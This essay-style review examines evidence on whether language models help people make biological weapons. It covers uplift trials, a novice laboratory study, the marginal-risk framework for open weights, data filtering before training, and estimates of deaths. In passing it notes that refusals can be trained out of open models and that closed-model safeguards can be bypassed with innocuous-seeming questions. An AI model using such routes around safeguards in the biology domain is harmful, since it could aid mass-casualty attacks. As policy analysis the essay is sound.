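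Two months later Anthropic tightened access again, with Claude Mythos 5. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates planned a new chemical weapon with the model's help, and three others used only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, though the trial had only ten participants and tested chemistry rather than biology. An exercise in plant biology worried the company more. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders guessed that the same work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

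Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. However, every team had a model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, and three teams on each side are too few to show that the advantage had disappeared. In the next round, with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the specialists did slightly better, although Anthropic reported that graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who answered said they could not have completed the task without the model.

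Anthropic decided that neither model had reached the higher threshold, but called the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones. It added filters that pass advanced biology questions from the public version, Claude Fable 5, to a less capable model, and planned to give vetted researchers fuller access. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card*, outside researchers urged the company to run larger tests with human participants and commission independent assessments.

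Readers can check these results more thoroughly than the conclusions Anthropic published in 2023, because they now include group sizes and average scores. But Anthropic wrote in the April report that it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2023, so the comparison leaves out the much better closed models that an attacker can use now.

### Novices in a laboratory

None of these trials involved laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. This was the trial by the nonprofit Active Site whose results surprised most forecasters. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety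 filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results.

Participants worked alone on five tasks, including three core tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus. The virus they used was harmless. They received safety training but no instruction in biology, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group the samples came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main question in advance, which was how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks.

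Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. That difference fell just short of significance in the full sample but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

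The trial tests the substitution principle more realistically than any written exercise. It also partly tests the blocker principle. If a lack of information that a model can supply were the main thing stopping beginners, supplying it should have let many more of them finish. But the researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the tasks in full, so the trial can't show how much those obstacles matter.

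Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies, funded the work. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the design. The registered plan makes it somewhat harder to choose a result to please either funder.

### How much a null result leaves open

Far too few people succeeded for the rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without to show that models don't help. The risk ratio is 0.79, meaning that people with models succeeded about a fifth less often. Two more successes among the 77 people with models would have raised the ratio to about 1.2, and models would have appeared to help.

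The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without a model is the internet-only group's 6.6%, the true rate with a model could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to about 17%. Models could therefore seriously hinder beginners, or they could more than double the number who can do the work, an increase that would matter to biosecurity officials.

The trial was so uninformative on this point because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

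The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a person with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. It is less trustworthy than the registered comparison because the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

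They also found that, at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the group with models had got past the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed all the earlier ones, so a few quick starters can put their group ahead at every step. Still, it fits the idea that models help people get started. An attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks, as the trial did, so one who got further might eventually finish.

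RAND's and OpenAI's results need the same caution. "No significant difference" was a fair description of both, but Peppin and colleagues went further, writing that the available evidence suggested models did not meaningfully increase the risk. Studies this small could have missed a meaningful increase. They do count against the strongest claim of 2023, that chatbots would soon make pandemic agents widely accessible to people with almost no training. An effect that large should have shown up in the laboratory trial, and it didn't, at least with the models of mid-2025.

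### Is tacit knowledge the real barrier?

Sceptics had often argued that beginners would fail because they lacked tacit knowledge. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments give this barrier too much weight, because people can put much of the knowledge that matters into words, and a model can then explain it to a beginner. It concludes that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". RAND published the paper a year after its own trial had found no benefit from using models.

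They support this conclusion with examples of what models can explain. These examples can show that a model's guidance is accurate, and they are relevant to the blocker principle if tacit skill matters less than people thought. But they can't show that a beginner could follow the guidance, and they can't replace the comparison with the web that 1a3orn demanded.

The laboratory trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without a teacher, although the task was thought to depend heavily on tacit skills, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. This barrier was therefore lower than expected, even for people without a language model. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and video may be better than a chatbot at teaching manual techniques.

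The models did worst at assembling pieces of DNA, where they should have had an advantage because the task depends largely on explicit knowledge and careful reasoning about sequences. They often got the sequences and materials wrong, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as everyone else's. Over the eight weeks, the people with models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

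Better models could change this, because developers can reduce errors such as wrong sequences. The trial's participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of practical virology questions with images, compared with 48% for Opus 4.6 and an average of 22% for human experts. Anthropic's reports that year still described calculation errors and overconfident plans that only an expert was likely to catch. The mid-2025 models had also done well on such tests but then helped less than expected in the laboratory, so nobody can predict from the newer scores how many novices would finish the same tasks today.

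All the models named in these trials are closed. Several groups used versions without safeguards, which are a reasonable stand-in for open-weight models of the same ability. They are less representative of the open-weight models people can download now, which may be weaker than those tested or may have had further training on biology. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

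## Did the critique change the debate over open weights?

1a3orn's essay was popular among people who work on AI risk, but there is little sign that it affected policy. Within nine months, a large group of researchers and a US government agency had both adopted its main demand, that a case against open models must compare them with what people can already use. The researchers had other sources for this idea and did not cite the essay.

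### Reception

LessWrong's *Open Source AI* page lists the essay with 79 comments and a score of 193 from readers' votes. No other post near the top of the page scores above 63. On the Effective Altruism Forum, freedomandutility's link to the essay scored 58. One commenter there, Ulrik Horn, couldn't see why some readers had voted against it. Horn thought fear of AI-assisted weapons might be a significant reason for recent policy in Britain and the United States, and that people should now go back and check the assumptions behind it.

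MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also made the essay optional reading for a discussion group in winter 2023–24. One of that week's main readings was the policy paper's section on risks. The organisers suggested discussing how access to a language model differs from access to the internet, if at all. The substitution principle is based on the same question, though the organisers don't say where they got it.

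Interest seems to have faded by the time of LessWrong's annual review of older posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, 662 of the 6,264 posts from 2023 received a nomination, and 209 of those received at least one review and a positive vote total. The ranked results include two other posts by 1a3orn but not "Propaganda or Science". Voters may not have rejected it, since a post also drops out if nobody reviews it.

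One undecided reader, the co-founder of a company that uses AI to design drugs, commented that biological risk had probably been the most important factor in whether to support a ban on powerful open models. After reading *Propaganda or Science*, the co-founder called the discussion valuable but still leaned towards a ban, at least until there was better evidence and stronger protection against pandemics.

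The essay did not prompt the first controlled trial either. Eight days after the essay appeared, Daniel Greene told readers of freedomandutility's post that RAND and Gryphon Scientific were already writing up such a trial.

### The marginal risk framework

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 colleagues published a fuller version of the comparison in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as how much open models increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to go through six steps, and they score seven existing studies on how well each followed those steps. The hackathon study is their example for biology.

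| Step | Score of the hackathon study | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, the attackers and their resources | Clear | Untrained individuals could obtain and create a pandemic pathogen |
| 2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models | Absent | No analysis of how a terrorist might proceed without a model |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Partial | Mentions some obstacles, such as immunity to past viruses, but not controls on buying materials |
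| 4. Show what open models add to the risk | Absent | No comparison with the internet, and no evidence on how well closed models' safeguards work |
| 5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk | Absent | Proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Absent | No analysis of how models will develop, or of how the internet might also help attackers |

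The hackathon study was missing more steps than any of the other six. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material completed them all. Kapoor and colleagues stress that a missing step doesn't make a study wrong, but does mean it can't show on its own that open models increase the risk. Gopal had already conceded the most important gap. The hackathon study's score for the fifth step seems a little harsh, because Kapoor and colleagues gave the policy paper at least partial credit for briefly discussing defences against cyberattacks that it hadn't tested either.

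The fourth step contains the substitution principle. In their example, an open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia only duplicates an existing risk. They make the blocker principle's point in a footnote, suggesting that access to information might not be a major barrier and that measures further along the path to a weapon might be stronger. But their framework also covers questions that 1a3orn's two tests leave out, such as how defenders will adapt and whether closed models are safer when people can get around their safeguards.

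Assessing marginal risk doesn't always favour open models. Kapoor and colleagues judge the risk added by open models to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the models have made these images much easier to produce and the images have already harmed many people. Some of 1a3orn's suspicion of funders is still warranted here, since several of the 25 researchers worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

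The framework's main limitation, which its creators acknowledge, is that it provides no way to weigh the added risk of releasing a model against the benefits, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release one. It also doesn't settle which side should bear the burden of proof. This matters when nobody has good evidence either way, because a developer who waits can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are published.

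### Did the framework come from the essay?

At least one of the 25, Stella Biderman, had taken part in the discussion of 1a3orn's essay. Biderman heads EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models. In the comments, Chris Leong argued that the hackathon study, despite its flaws, was enough to justify temporary regulation. Biderman replied that it provided no evidence that language models increase the risk. Leong thought Biderman was using "evidence" in a stricter sense, and answered that people sometimes have to act on weaker evidence than they would like.

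The framework later addressed the disagreement in this exchange, but the exchange doesn't show where the framework came from. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* doesn't cite the essay. Kapoor and colleagues say they based their six steps on threat modelling, a method from computer security. For the point about barriers other than information, they cite an article by Batalis that *Foreign Policy* published three days after the essay. Biderman may have passed on something from the comments, but it is at least as likely that several people independently noticed the missing control group, since it was easy to notice.

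### What governments did

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published the report that President Biden's executive order had called for. The agency had asked for public comments in February. Its report, too, assessed open models by their marginal risk. It concluded that the evidence was not good enough either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and be ready to act if the risks grew.

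Like 1a3orn, the NTIA concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a ban. But it left open the possibility of the later restrictions that 1a3orn feared.

One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* had thought it "quite possible" that the government would ban open models above GPT-4's level within two years because of biological risk, and would have been only mildly surprised by a ban on models at GPT-4's level. Anthropic's safety policy already required protections for such models, and the company wanted the policy to be a template for legislation.

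The two years ended in November 2025 without such a ban in the United States. Meta had released an open-weight model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in July 2024, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was considerably stronger at mathematics and programming. President Trump revoked Biden's order that month. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the new administration encouraged companies to release open models, mainly to promote innovation and American influence abroad. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the most expensive models, including open ones, to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons, but the governor vetoed it.

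The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but the exemption does not cover the most powerful ones.

The commenter had claimed only that a ban was quite possible, so the lack of one is weak evidence against the forecast. It is even weaker evidence that 1a3orn's argument won, since the reasons given in the Action Plan had little to do with the quality of the biological evidence.

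### Testing and filtering before release

Some developers now run the kind of risk assessment that Seger and colleagues recommended. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one for misuse to find out how dangerous other people could make it. OpenAI reported that even this version was less capable in biology than its closed model o3 and fell below the threshold for high risk in its safety policy. The version was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

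This is a better test than checking whether the released model refuses dangerous questions, because anyone can remove the refusals. It also assesses marginal risk, since OpenAI compared its model with others that people could already use. But the baseline for such comparisons moves with each new open model. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last open one, small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no single assessment would reveal.

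Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Soice and colleagues had proposed this in the classroom study, and 1a3orn had joked that "biotechnology-neutered models" must be safe to publish. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* took the idea seriously. The commenter thought training refusals into an open model was pointless, and suggested that developers instead remove professional-level material on subjects such as human pathogens before training. Putting the knowledge back would require the sensitive material, a lot of computing power and rare expertise, and the commenter argued that anyone with those resources could simply hire a biologist.

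The commenter also suggested that a regulator could check the result by giving the model the opening pages of specialist documents and seeing whether it could continue them accurately. Only models somewhat larger than GPT-4 would need the check, and people who adapted an existing open model would not have to worry about it. The commenter expected this requirement to hold back open developers much less than the cost of training such large models does.

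In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues, including Biderman, tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several small language models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the subject and did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the researchers had removed, far more than models with other safeguards could.

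This partly supports 1a3orn's joke, because the missing knowledge was hard to restore. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. That is a serious weakness if 1a3orn is right that most of the information is easy to find on the web. An attacker could find the papers and ask the model to explain them, which is roughly the tutoring that Gopal was worried about. Filtering should work best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It is unclear whether filtering would work as well in much larger models, which might infer some of the missing material from general biology.

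### How many deaths would open release cause?

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers both the benefits and the dangers of open weights. Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

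Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt put Covid's death toll at around 30 million and thought that open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or the average pandemic would have to be deadlier than Covid. Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists.

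A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* argued in 2023 that if Covid escaped from a laboratory by accident, starting a pandemic may not be very hard, yet apparently nobody has done it on purpose. The commenter bet that smarter models wouldn't change that. This gives defenders of open models a good reason to lower Greenblatt's estimate, but perhaps not to dismiss it. Raising the yearly chance of another Covid by even one in 10,000 would add 3,000 expected deaths a year.

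*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), published a year before Greenblatt's essay, defends open models much more firmly. It argues that AI "does little to elevate existing biosecurity risks" and is even less useful for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. It cites OpenAI's 2024 study in support, but that trial was too small to justify so firm a claim. 1a3orn found the same fault in the policy paper. The comparison with cyberattacks is also out of date, because the paper found no evidence that AI could discover previously unknown security flaws, and AI systems have since discovered many.

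A better reply to Greenblatt follows from the framework of Kapoor and colleagues, who warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 depends on closed models' safeguards being good enough to stop attackers. If an attacker can get much the same help from a closed model, by bypassing its safeguards or by asking innocent-sounding questions as 1a3orn suggested, publishing the weights adds fewer deaths than Greenblatt estimated. The total danger would be no smaller, but withholding the weights would prevent less of it.
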